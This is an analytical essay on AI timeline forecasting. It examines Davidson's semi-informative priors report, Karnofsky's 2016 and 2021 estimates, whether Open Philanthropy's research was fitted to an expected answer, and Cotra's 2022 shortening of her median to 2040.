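When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance of 16 more is 363/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 1 − 1063/1079, or 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 1 − 163/179, or 8.9%.

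| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research | Chance in the 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures | Years of research needed for even odds, as seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 99 |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 299 |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 999 |

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson described all his arguments for it as "fairly weak". He drew them from four groups of comparable cases.

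He considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build the most relevant group. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he drew three estimates from it for the chance of success in the first year. The lowest he thought defensible was 1/3000, which gives AGI a 3% chance in the first century of research. His conservative estimate was 1/300, which gives it 25% over the same period, and his optimistic one was 1/50, which gives it 50% within fifty years.

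Inventions that transform work and society are rare. Assuming that history contains two of them, and allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, he concluded that AGI's first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He also checked that his method would not predict too many such inventions. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and fewer than 0.5 are expected to arrive per decade, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. A stricter expectation lowers the limit to 1/300. The research group AI Impacts had also found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. This was the best data he had, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI.

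He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". That best guess was the conservative estimate from the group he trusted most. The figure from mathematics would have given 6.4% by 2036, and the optimistic estimate 12%.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then sees fifty years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thought was too large a drop, since fifty failures are not very surprising at those odds. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which he thought was too small a drop. He preferred values between a half and one. In his central case, using a half lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

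An early start date lowers the estimate much less when earlier years count for less. One could start counting in 5000 BC, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation. If a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 2010s, the chance of AGI by 2036 then drops to about 0.2%. Davidson reduced the weight of earlier years in line with population, economic growth or technological progress. The millennia before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the central result is about 3%.

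### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years have the same defect on a smaller scale. AI was a tiny field in 1957 and a large one in 2020, yet each year counts as one trial. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far.

He justified the percentage with a model from the economics of growth, in which the level of technology, *A*, improves at the rate

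d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*.

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant and *φ* measures how far past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The historical record suggests that *φ* is less than 1, in which case the equation gives *A* = *kR*^(1/(1−*φ*)), where *R* is the total research done so far and *k* is another constant. Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If equal percentage improvements in AI have an equal chance of producing AGI, so do equal percentage increases in total research.

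A fast-growing field completes more of these trials each year than a slow-growing one. Davidson set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same forecast as before. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI had grown faster, at 11% a year.

Each year of AI research then counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, so the 64 years of failure become 160 and the sixteen years to 2036 become 40. The formula now gives 40/499, or 8%, about twice the result for calendar years. The extra past failures lower the estimate, but the extra future attempts raise it by more.

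His third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Using this definition requires an exchange rate between computation and research, which Davidson derived from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Cotra also used. The study found a 44-fold saving in computation, or about five and a half halvings, over a period in which total AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

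He started from a dollar's worth of computation at 1956 prices and ended with GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Computation grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude over that span, mostly because it became cheaper. At his conversion rate, this equals about 190 ordinary years of failed research. By 2036 he expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold and the largest training run to cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Depending on that cost, this adds about 36 to 70 ordinary years, for a probability of roughly 7% to 13%.

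Davidson also tried setting the first-trial probability from biology, though he conceded that this strayed from the spirit of the exercise. One version gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, Cotra's lifetime figure before she adjusted it upwards. Another gives a 50% chance by her figure for evolution, and starts counting trials only when developers can afford to run something like a brain for two weeks, long enough to fix bugs. GPT-3 had exceeded that starting point by a factor of only 300, so there were few failures to lower the estimate. A third version spreads most of the probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude between the computation needed for the two-week run and the figure for evolution. Averaged over the two spending forecasts, these versions gave 12%, 18% and 22%. Including the exchange-rate method, which gave about 10%, the overall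 figure for computation was 15%.

Davidson took the fall in prices, the $100 billion and the estimate for evolution from Cotra's draft. His highest results therefore share some of her assumptions, and the two reports are not independent evidence about AGI.

### From three counts to 8%

Davidson combined the three definitions by giving each an initial weight and reserving some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020, which reduced the influence of versions that assigned a high probability to early success. For example, if two versions start with equal weight, and one gave a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 while the other gave 25%, the first ends up with two-thirds of the weight and the second with one-third.

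He did this three times, with cautious, central and aggressive inputs.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date (about 2000 or after) | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
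| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth of AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of largest training run by 2036 | – | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The report gives its central result as 7.3%, 7.5% and 8.0% in different places, but Davidson did not think the digits after the first were meaningful. Calendar years contribute a little over one percentage point of the 8%, and researcher-years contribute a little over two. About half comes from computation, the most speculative of the three.

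Even the aggressive inputs give no median date this century. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, puts the central forecast at about 11% by 2050. It also gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is apparently the result for 2036 instead. In the simplest version, with calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median date is 2383. Each year that passes without AGI makes that date two years later, one because a year has gone by and one because the estimated probability for each future year falls.

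The figure for 2100 also depends on Davidson's assumptions that, after 2036, growth in AI research would fall to about 4% a year and spending on computation would stay constant. Faster growth would have meant more trials and a higher probability. Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 78% chance by 2100. The two forecasts, both from one small research team, are far apart for 2100 but fairly close for 2036.

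### Which way the choices moved the answer

Davidson reported so many intermediate results that readers can see how most of his decisions affected the forecast. Each row below changes one decision and leaves the others alone.

| Davidson's choice | Alternative | By 2036 with his choice | By 2036 with the alternative | Effect of his choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/300 (calendar years) | Laplace's 1/2 | 4% | 20% | Later |
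| First-trial probability of 1/300 (calendar years) | 1/100, the top of his range | 4% | 9% | Later |
| AGI as a single achievement (calendar years) | Two independent achievements, both necessary | 4% | 5% | Later |
| Start in 1956 (researcher-years) | Start in 2000 | 8% | 10% | Later |
| Counting researcher-years | Counting calendar years | 8% | 4% | Earlier |
| Ordinary research grows 4.3% a year (researcher-years) | 8.6% a year | 8% | 5% | Earlier |
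| One virtual success (researcher-years) | Half a virtual success | 8% | 6% | Earlier |
| No use of evidence about current AI (final estimate) | Assume no AGI by 2025 | 8% | 5% | Earlier |

The biggest change by far, the rejection of Laplace's rule, made AGI look less likely. This is strong evidence against tailoring, though not as strong as the size of the change suggests, because few readers would have accepted a method that gave the Dartmouth researchers a 91% chance of success by 1966. The choice of 1/300 is stronger evidence, because Davidson could have defended 1/100 with what he knew, and that would have doubled the result for calendar years.

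A critic who suspects that Davidson fitted his method to an expected answer has more grounds for doing so here. The simplest version of the method gave 4%. He then added two other ways of counting, both of which raised the estimate, and combined the results with intuitive weights to reach 8%. He reasoned, sensibly, that research and computation were growing unusually fast and that a forecast should take this into account. But another author could have given the computation trials less weight because they were speculative, a reason Davidson himself listed. Readers cannot tell from the report whether a sense of the right answer influenced him, but they can see the separate results and apply their own weights with an online tool.

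### What a figure below 5% requires

Davidson's framework gives little weight to the common sceptical argument that researchers have been promising AGI since the 1950s. In the simplest version, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives AGI a 5.1% chance in the first sixteen years of research. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next sixteen is 4.2%. The drop is small because someone who expected the work to take about three centuries would not be surprised that it has taken more than 64 years.

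The result falls below 5% only if the first-trial probability is lower than about 1/240. A person with that prior would have expected in 1956 that reaching even odds of success would take at least 240 years of research. A result of 1% requires an expectation of about 1,500 years. Davidson's threshold of about 5% rests on this reasoning, and a sceptic has to defend such a long expected wait on grounds other than the record of failure.

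The 64 years of failure since 1956 count heavily against optimists. On Laplace's assumptions, including them lowers the chance of success over sixteen years from 94% to 20%. However hopeful somebody was in 1956, counting calendar years from that date can't give more than 20% for 2036. Davidson thought the main lesson of this record was that it should curb confidence in very short timelines.

A sceptic can still get below 5% without assuming a project of many centuries. Suppose that AGI requires three separate breakthroughs, that none has happened after 64 years, and that success with one is no evidence of how difficult the others are. Even on Laplace's generous assumptions, each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. Davidson worked out this example in an appendix but left it out of his estimate because it depends on knowing how much work remains. He also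 thought it extreme to assume independence. Under that assumption, even if researchers had already made 997 of a thousand necessary breakthroughs, their success would be no reason to expect the last three to be easier.

This bears on the claim that the framework guarantees a probability large enough to justify Open Philanthropy's programme. The mathematics sets no floor at 5%, and Davidson's own cautious inputs give 1%. But Davidson's question excludes one of the most common reasons for a low figure, the observation that the AI of the day is a long way from human ability. Someone who gives that reason can accept the whole report and still put the probability well below 8%.

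### The reviews, and the trouble with a first trial

Academics from outside Open Philanthropy reviewed the report, and Davidson linked to their reviews and his replies in Appendix 15. The reviewers objected mostly to the form of the estimate.

Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, wrote that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions and conclusions in the opening pages, so that a trusting reader can skip the rest. He contrasted this with papers whose "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". The published report opens with a long summary and a table of inputs, but a reader still has to go to the notes to learn that the recluse knows AI will become a serious science, or that growth slows after 2036.

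The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the numbers were too precise. Davidson adopted their suggestion that the number of virtual successes should depend on the comparable cases. If AGI closely resembles one group of projects that were all about equally hard, a forecaster can be confident of its difficulty and should use more virtual successes. If it loosely resembles several very different groups, the forecaster should use fewer.

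Halpern considered the report the most serious attempt he knew of to estimate when AGI would arrive, but he was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. For example, a probability of one half for heads doesn't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. Davidson's range of inputs partly meets this objection, though he then averages them into one number. Halpern also doubted that the probability of AGI by 2036 was very interesting apart from the decisions somebody might base on it.

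None of these objections implies that 8% is too high or too low. Reviewers proposed other comparisons that might have changed the figure, such as with the ancient ambitions of immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. They also suggested hard business problems and the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version, such as the century between Charles Babbage's designs and modern computers. Davidson listed these suggestions in a note but did not work out the first-trial probabilities they would imply. The ancient ambitions would presumably have lowered his estimate.

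A more basic objection is that AI research does not consist of trials. Researchers do not make one attempt at AGI a year with the same chance of success each time, and a field's first year is the least likely to succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* did not think it made sense to treat a "first trial" as "a clear-cut thing", let alone to give it a probability that affects all the later ones, and called the resulting prior useless.

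Davidson had anticipated much of this in Appendix 12, where he argued that the trials are dispensable. One can begin instead with a curve showing how likely it is, as seen from 1956, that AGI will take any given number of years. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance that it takes exactly *n* years is approximately

*β* / (*β* + *n*)², where *β* = *N* − 1.

The first-trial probability is then the height at which the curve begins. A forecaster can set it by estimating how likely AGI is to arrive within a century, without having to think about trials. An estimate of 25% again gives a first-trial probability of 1/300.

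Davidson argued that any other reasonable curve would change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the assumptions about the difficulty of AGI, the lesson of past failures and the growth of research stayed the same. If the annual chance stayed at 1/300 regardless of past failures, the result would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. If AGI required a hundred independent achievements, with the same 25% chance of completing them all in the first century, the result would be 6.9%. That version gives almost no chance of success in the early years, which addresses the complaint about 1957. He acknowledged that his argument was not conclusive and that he had tried only a few alternatives.

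The appendix makes clear what the first-trial probability means but adds no evidence for its value. The claim that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century of 1956 still rests on the four groups of comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor require such forecasts to be based on past events that are similar enough to the predicted one. Davidson himself says that his most relevant group is a hand-picked list of successes and that his best data concern mathematical proofs.

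Davidson also considered whether the same method would give a respectable probability to the discovery of the philosopher's stone. He thought not, because no serious science is looking for it, people have been failing to find it for much longer, and there is far more reason to believe it impossible. He proposed a better test for future research, which was to apply the method to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and see how well it predicted them.

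Some readers thought Davidson had left out reasons for an earlier date. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if the number of people able to ask when AGI will arrive grows exponentially until it does, about half of all those who ever ask will do so during the last doubling. Someone who considers himself a random member of this group should therefore expect AGI fairly soon. Davidson's estimate does not use this argument, which assumes that people may reason as if they had been drawn at random from everyone who will ever ask, an assumption philosophers dispute.

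### The evidence that the recluse lacks

Davidson offered 8% as a prior, not as his full opinion about AGI. It is a starting point for someone who has not yet considered what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what it might take to build a better one. He wrote that the more confidence people have in such evidence, the less they should rely on his report.

He suggested which way some of this evidence would move the figure. Surveys of AI experts and Cotra's report both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades, so a reader who trusts either should raise the estimate. The evidence from economic history is mixed. American income per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which makes a technology that would cause explosive growth seem less likely. But several models fitted to the much longer record of world output predict faster growth this century.

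The limits of the AI systems of 2021 were a reason to lower the probability of AGI, at least for the next few years. Those systems could not run a company or conduct scientific research, and Davidson did not think they were improving fast enough to do so soon. A reader can allow for this by assuming that no AGI will arrive before some later date. If that date is the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%, because five of the sixteen years are removed from the forecast period and counted as further years of failure to develop AGI.

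## What Holden Karnofsky estimated before and after the reports

Accusing a forecaster of confirming a belief requires knowing what the belief was. Part of Open Philanthropy's belief is on record, because Karnofsky published a probability four years before Cotra's report and another a few months after Davidson's.

### The estimate of 2016

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield an estimate of at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. He gave no upper limit or median date.

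He also tried to define transformative AI. An AI system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that went on to transform the world. It would also qualify if it could do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. AI-based surveillance or weaponry would qualify if it drove a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

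There was little published evidence on when advanced AI would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed it for Open Philanthropy in a short study, last updated in July 2016. The study covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which Karnofsky considered a mostly stricter standard than his own. Muehlhauser thought only one survey had asked a sensibly chosen group of experts. For that survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom approached the hundred most-cited living AI scientists and asked them to name the years by which such AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The means were 2034, 2072 and 2168, because some respondents expected a very long wait.

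By either measure, the 10% date fell within Karnofsky's twenty years, but he put little weight on it. He suspected that the scientists had answered without much thought, and that people willing to answer such questions were unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He also thought the scientists might have overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field, which would make their dates too late.

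The other published method, which Cotra later built on, was to estimate when a computer as powerful as the brain would be affordable. The answers ranged from "already" to 2087. Muehlhauser gave the method very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

Muehlhauser summarized what anyone knew about these timelines as "Very little." His 70% confidence interval for the wait was 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems rash and a longer one overconfident. The median published forecast had in fact been moving about one year later each year.

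He also noticed that he could sometimes persuade people in conversation that one part of their reasoning was wrong, for instance about how to extrapolate from decades in which AI had received little investment, but they rarely changed their overall estimate. This bears directly on the charge of fitting, because he concluded that the parts they had been discussing may never have supported the estimate, and added that this might be true of his own forecasts.

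### Three friends and a list of problems

Karnofsky based his 10% estimate mainly on conversations. His closest technical advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all early-career AI researchers. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

With three other young researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and that nobody had reproduced in a machine, and discussed how researchers might solve each one. The list did not look especially long, and several problems might have the same solution. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where one could name several hard steps in advance, some with long delays for experiments and regulators.

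This reflected a disagreement about whether AI would need a specialised algorithm for every human ability. Many people Karnofsky spoke to assumed it would. Others thought a few general methods might cover most abilities, and recent results gave their view some support. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had cut the error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The same approach was working on speech, translation and Atari games. Karnofsky thought it a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough. He published a probability of at least 10% within twenty years, based on the combined views of the people working on the list.

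He accepted that AI researchers had badly overestimated their progress at least once, in the field's early decades, and that he might well have believed them. But they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s, so he only partly discounted their optimism. He also denied that he was merely failing to prove the probability low. He thought he could tell 5% from 10%, and gave examples of things he put at 5% or less over the same twenty years, such as stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat.

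An outsider could check very little of this. Karnofsky said that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he did not expect the post to be highly convincing. He thought readers could reach the same conclusion about the core problems only by becoming experts or finding advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his. One of his reservations, given in a companion post, was that he might be in an "echo chamber" formed by those advisers and by effective altruism. He had tried to counter this by asking 35 AI researchers from outside his circle to talk, looking especially for sceptics, and 25 had agreed by then. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, and most of those he did meet had not spent much time on the question.

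The charge of selection bias is stronger against Karnofsky's 2016 estimate than against either of the later reports, because half a dozen people, three of them his friends, supplied most of the evidence, and he had no published model that a critic could run with different inputs.

### The estimate of 2021

Five years later, Karnofsky gave a fuller forecast in *AI Timelines* of a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. In his later post on bounding timelines, he said how far someone could depart from these figures before he would struggle to understand their reasoning.

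| By | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with | AI researchers, from a survey | Cotra's report, as he summarised it | Davidson's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | More than 10% | 10% to 50% | About 20% | More than 10% | 8% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | About 50% | About 50% (by 2055) | 13% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | About 70% | About 80% | 20% |

He gave no formula for combining the sources. A simple average of the last three columns, using Cotra's 15% for 2036, gives roughly 14%, 38% and 57%. His figures for the later dates are higher, and much closer to Cotra's and the survey's than to Davidson's.

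This is because he used the sources for different purposes. He took Cotra's report and the survey as estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, and used Davidson's report to judge how sceptical to be of any such estimate before looking at the details. He concluded from it that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because the history of AI is short and investment is growing fast. This was a legitimate use of Davidson's figure, which Davidson had offered as a starting point and not as a full opinion, but it meant that the lowest of the three forecasts had little visible effect on the result.

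The survey was not a neutral check either. Karnofsky used its earlier forecasts, though he noted that the minority of respondents who were asked a slightly different question gave much later dates.

Karnofsky's adjustments for caution mostly moved his estimates later. He wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" not to see transformative AI by 2060, which on other subjects would mean a 60% to 65% chance. He lowered the figure to 50% because he thought a claim this large carried a burden of proof. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he said he made more of this kind of adjustment than Cotra did. The head of Open Philanthropy thus had a median about ten years later than the one in its best-known report, although he called that report the biggest input to his thinking that did not depend on trusting other people.

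However, he thought Cotra's report slightly understated the chance of transformative AI by 2036, because profitable AI products could attract investment, which would speed up research and lead to more products. He then listed reasons for doubt, including that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and left his estimate at "at least 10%".

### Two studies of economic growth

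Many economists would object to all of these forecasts on the ground that an economy transformed by AI would be unlike anything on record. Open Philanthropy's staff studied this objection twice. For both studies, Karnofsky took "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, which is somewhat higher than the 20% to 30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

David Roodman's study of 2020 projected the long history of world output forward. Over thousands of years growth has sped up as the economy has become larger, perhaps because more people have more ideas, which in turn support more people. In the simplest model of this kind, output *Y* grows according to

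d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. If *b* were zero, the economy would always take the same time to double. With *b* above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that *b* is 1, so that each takes half as long, and that one doubling takes a thousand years. The next takes 500, the one after that 250, and however many doublings one adds, the total never reaches 2,000 years. The equation therefore predicts infinite output at a definite date. That can't happen, but the result suggests that growth could become extremely fast before something stops it. Roodman's projection, as Karnofsky reported it, implied explosive growth some time between 2043 and 2065.

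This calculation does not include AI, so it can't show that AI would be the cause. It also fits the recent past badly. The richest countries have grown at about 2% a year since 1900, without the acceleration the equation requires.

Davidson took up that difficulty in a second report of 2021, which used economic theory as well as history to examine whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth. An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and educate people, so a shortage of workers normally limits how much extra machines are worth. If AI could replace workers in most jobs, that limit would largely disappear, and the economy could use its output to make more AI "workers", which would produce more output. According to Open Philanthropy's reading list, Davidson found it plausible that growth could be ten times faster by 2100. He concluded that economics gives no good reason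 to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century.

That conclusion is modest and gives no date. Economists reviewed Davidson's report, some sceptically, and Open Philanthropy linked to the exchanges. No outsiders had reviewed Roodman's study, although Davidson's report used much of its analysis. For Karnofsky, both studies weakened an argument for very low probabilities. They gave little basis for choosing between 2040 and 2090.

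### Did the research confirm what he already thought?

In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and in 2021 he gave it more than 10%. Open Philanthropy's staff produced several long reports between the two estimates. A critic can fairly ask what purpose the reports served if the key estimate stayed the same.

Some of Karnofsky's own account could support the charge of bias. He wrote in *AI Timelines* that he and some colleagues had suspected for several years that this might be the most important century in human history, because of AI. They commissioned the reports partly to state the argument clearly enough for experts to refute it. He thought the argument had survived, and he believed it more strongly than before. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but thought some risk of self-delusion was acceptable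 "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most".

The reasons behind the figure had also changed almost completely. In 2016 Karnofsky relied on his advisers' list of core problems and gave little weight to surveys and comparisons with the brain. In 2021 his table of evidence didn't include the list, and its two main entries were a survey and a comparison with the brain. Muehlhauser had described how people revise their reasoning but keep their estimate. One would expect this pattern if the 10% had never depended on the reasons given for it.

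But we would also expect new reasons for the same conclusion if the advisers had judged well in 2016 and better methods then gave a similar answer. That agreement supports the estimate only if the later methods could have given a different answer. In his 2016 post, Karnofsky said in advance what would have lowered his estimate: a longer and more varied list of core problems, lower odds from his advisers, surveys with a much later 10% date, and hardware trends that put brain-like computing power several decades away.

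Cotra's report tested the last of these, because including the cost of training could have left almost no chance by 2036. The long-horizon anchor alone does give that result, but her mixture of anchors still gave about 15%. However, she chose the weights by judgment, knowing what Karnofsky had published.

Davidson published a central estimate of 8%, below the minimum that Karnofsky, his employer's leader, had publicly set. Eight months later, Karnofsky wrote that he did not have much sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 under 10%. The two positions are compatible, since Davidson had left out everything specific about current AI. But an organisation that demanded agreement could easily have raised 8% to 10%, because a first-trial probability of 1/200 instead of 1/300, well within Davidson's range, would have put his result above 10%. Still, the gap is small, and publishing a slightly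 low number had little downside when Karnofsky could cite it as a reason not to be surprised by early AI.

The match between Karnofsky's two forecasts is also weaker than it first appears. "At least 10%" is a lower limit, so his best guess could have risen from 11% to 20% between the two posts without any change in what he wrote. And if he had spread a 10% chance of transformative AI evenly over the twenty years from 2016, five years without it should have cut the chance of its arrival by 2036 to just under 8%. To stay at 10%, he would have had to raise his estimate for the remaining fifteen years slightly. The cut would have been smaller if, as seems likely, he had expected most of the chance to fall in the 2030s.

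The views of the people around him are harder to establish. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled in a reply to Yudkowsky that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. He was writing eight years afterwards, but if his memory is accurate, Cotra's median was later than the common view among her colleagues' advisers. Someone trying to confirm that view would have produced a date in the 2030s.

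The only evidence that the research confirmed Karnofsky's earlier view is the near-term figure, and that evidence is weak. In 2016 he published nothing about the later dates that the research could confirm.

### Why 10% mattered and the median did not

Karnofsky started the AI programme without stating a median estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. He needed only a reasonable chance that it was less than a century away.

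He chose twenty years because philanthropy is so slow that a technology that might arrive within that time is already urgent. The short period also answered an objection he had long taken seriously and had believed, that transformative AI would be built with methods so different from those of the day that safety research done in advance would be useless. That argument is strong if the technology is eighty years away but much weaker if it is fifteen. Karnofsky therefore needed the near-term probability to show both that the problem was pressing and that there was useful work to do on it, which is why he said the cause would have had a lower priority without it.

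In the 2021 forecast, the chance of AI by 2036 was 10% and the median was 2060. If the median moved to 2080 but the chance by 2036 stayed at 10%, a grant that is useful only if AI arrives by 2036 would be worth as much as before. The same grant would be worth a fifth as much if that chance fell to 2%, even with the median still at 2060.

Funding decisions seem to have followed this logic. In December 2025 a commenter who had overseen Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, replied to Yudkowsky's criticism of the funder's dates. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had felt like "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that he had spent much time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared himself to a trader who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without working out the full range of its future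 prices. By the time of this reply, he expected transformative AI much sooner than he had in 2021.

A late median therefore did not threaten the AI programme. Anyone at Open Philanthropy who wanted to protect its budget had a reason to defend the 10% estimate but hardly any reason to argue for a median earlier than 2050 or 2060. Davidson's 8% was more awkward because it concerned the period on which Karnofsky had based his case. But Karnofsky had also written in 2016 that he was highly confident only of a 1% chance, and he never said how far below 10% the chance would have to fall before Open Philanthropy should spend the money on something else.

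## Shorter dates in 2022 and 2023, and what later data showed

In August 2022, less than two years after releasing her report, Cotra published a personal forecast that moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

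| By | Report of 2020 | Revision of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | About 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% |

The chance of transformative AI by 2036, which had mattered most to Open Philanthropy, more than doubled, and the odds tripled from about 3:17 to about 7:13. Cotra pointed out that this implied everything she had seen or worked out since 2020 had to be three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

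The new numbers were judgments about particular dates, and the curve through them was uneven. Cotra also gave a 10% chance by 2026, which left five percentage points for the four years to 2030 and twenty for the next six. A commenter on Cotra's post plotted the figures and thought the dip in yearly probability before 2030 was unjustified. The slow rise after 2040 is easier to defend. Spending on training can grow quickly while it is small. But if years of rapid growth have not produced transformative AI, developers will struggle to keep raising spending at the same rate.

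### A lower bar, second thoughts and a few new facts

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had changed her mind about what transformative AI would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, and automating this work made the field ten times faster, the AI scientist would arrive one year after the automation. The date that matters is therefore roughly when machine-learning research is automated. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

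This argument assumes that a shortage of skilled labour is what holds AI research back. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers to finish large experiments, automating everything else they do will speed the field up by much less than ten times.

The lower bar also changed her view of horizons, or how long a model runs before it gets feedback in training. She had expected a transformative model to need training in how to learn difficult new skills, with each attempt taking as long as a person needs to learn one. Such training would have been very expensive, and she had seen little evidence since 2020 that it was getting cheaper, but she now doubted that the first transformative models would need it. Coding models trained on short tasks, even inefficiently, might on their own speed up AI research enough to meet the lower bar.

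She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. The new anchor needed about a thirtieth of the computation of the short-horizon anchor, because it assumed feedback about once per subjective second instead of about every 32 seconds on average. She also decided that her hardware and algorithm forecasts should allow for profitable AI products attracting investment and early AI systems helping with research.

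These four reasons did not depend on anything that had happened in AI since 2020, but three others involved facts. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but her model had already given an 80% chance that scaling would be enough, so this changed her forecast only a little. Systems had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, though she was unsure how much that should count. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In the worked example of the medium-horizon anchor, correcting this error would move the crossing from 2043 to about 2040.

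Some considerations pointed to later dates, including possible regulation and the enormous investment that training would require. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after its model, also found that large models should be trained on more data than Cotra had assumed, which takes more computation for a model of a given size. Commenters disagreed about whether this should move her forecast later, because the same result suggested that a model smaller than the brain might match the brain if it had enough data. Cotra thought all these considerations were weaker than the ones that made her dates earlier.

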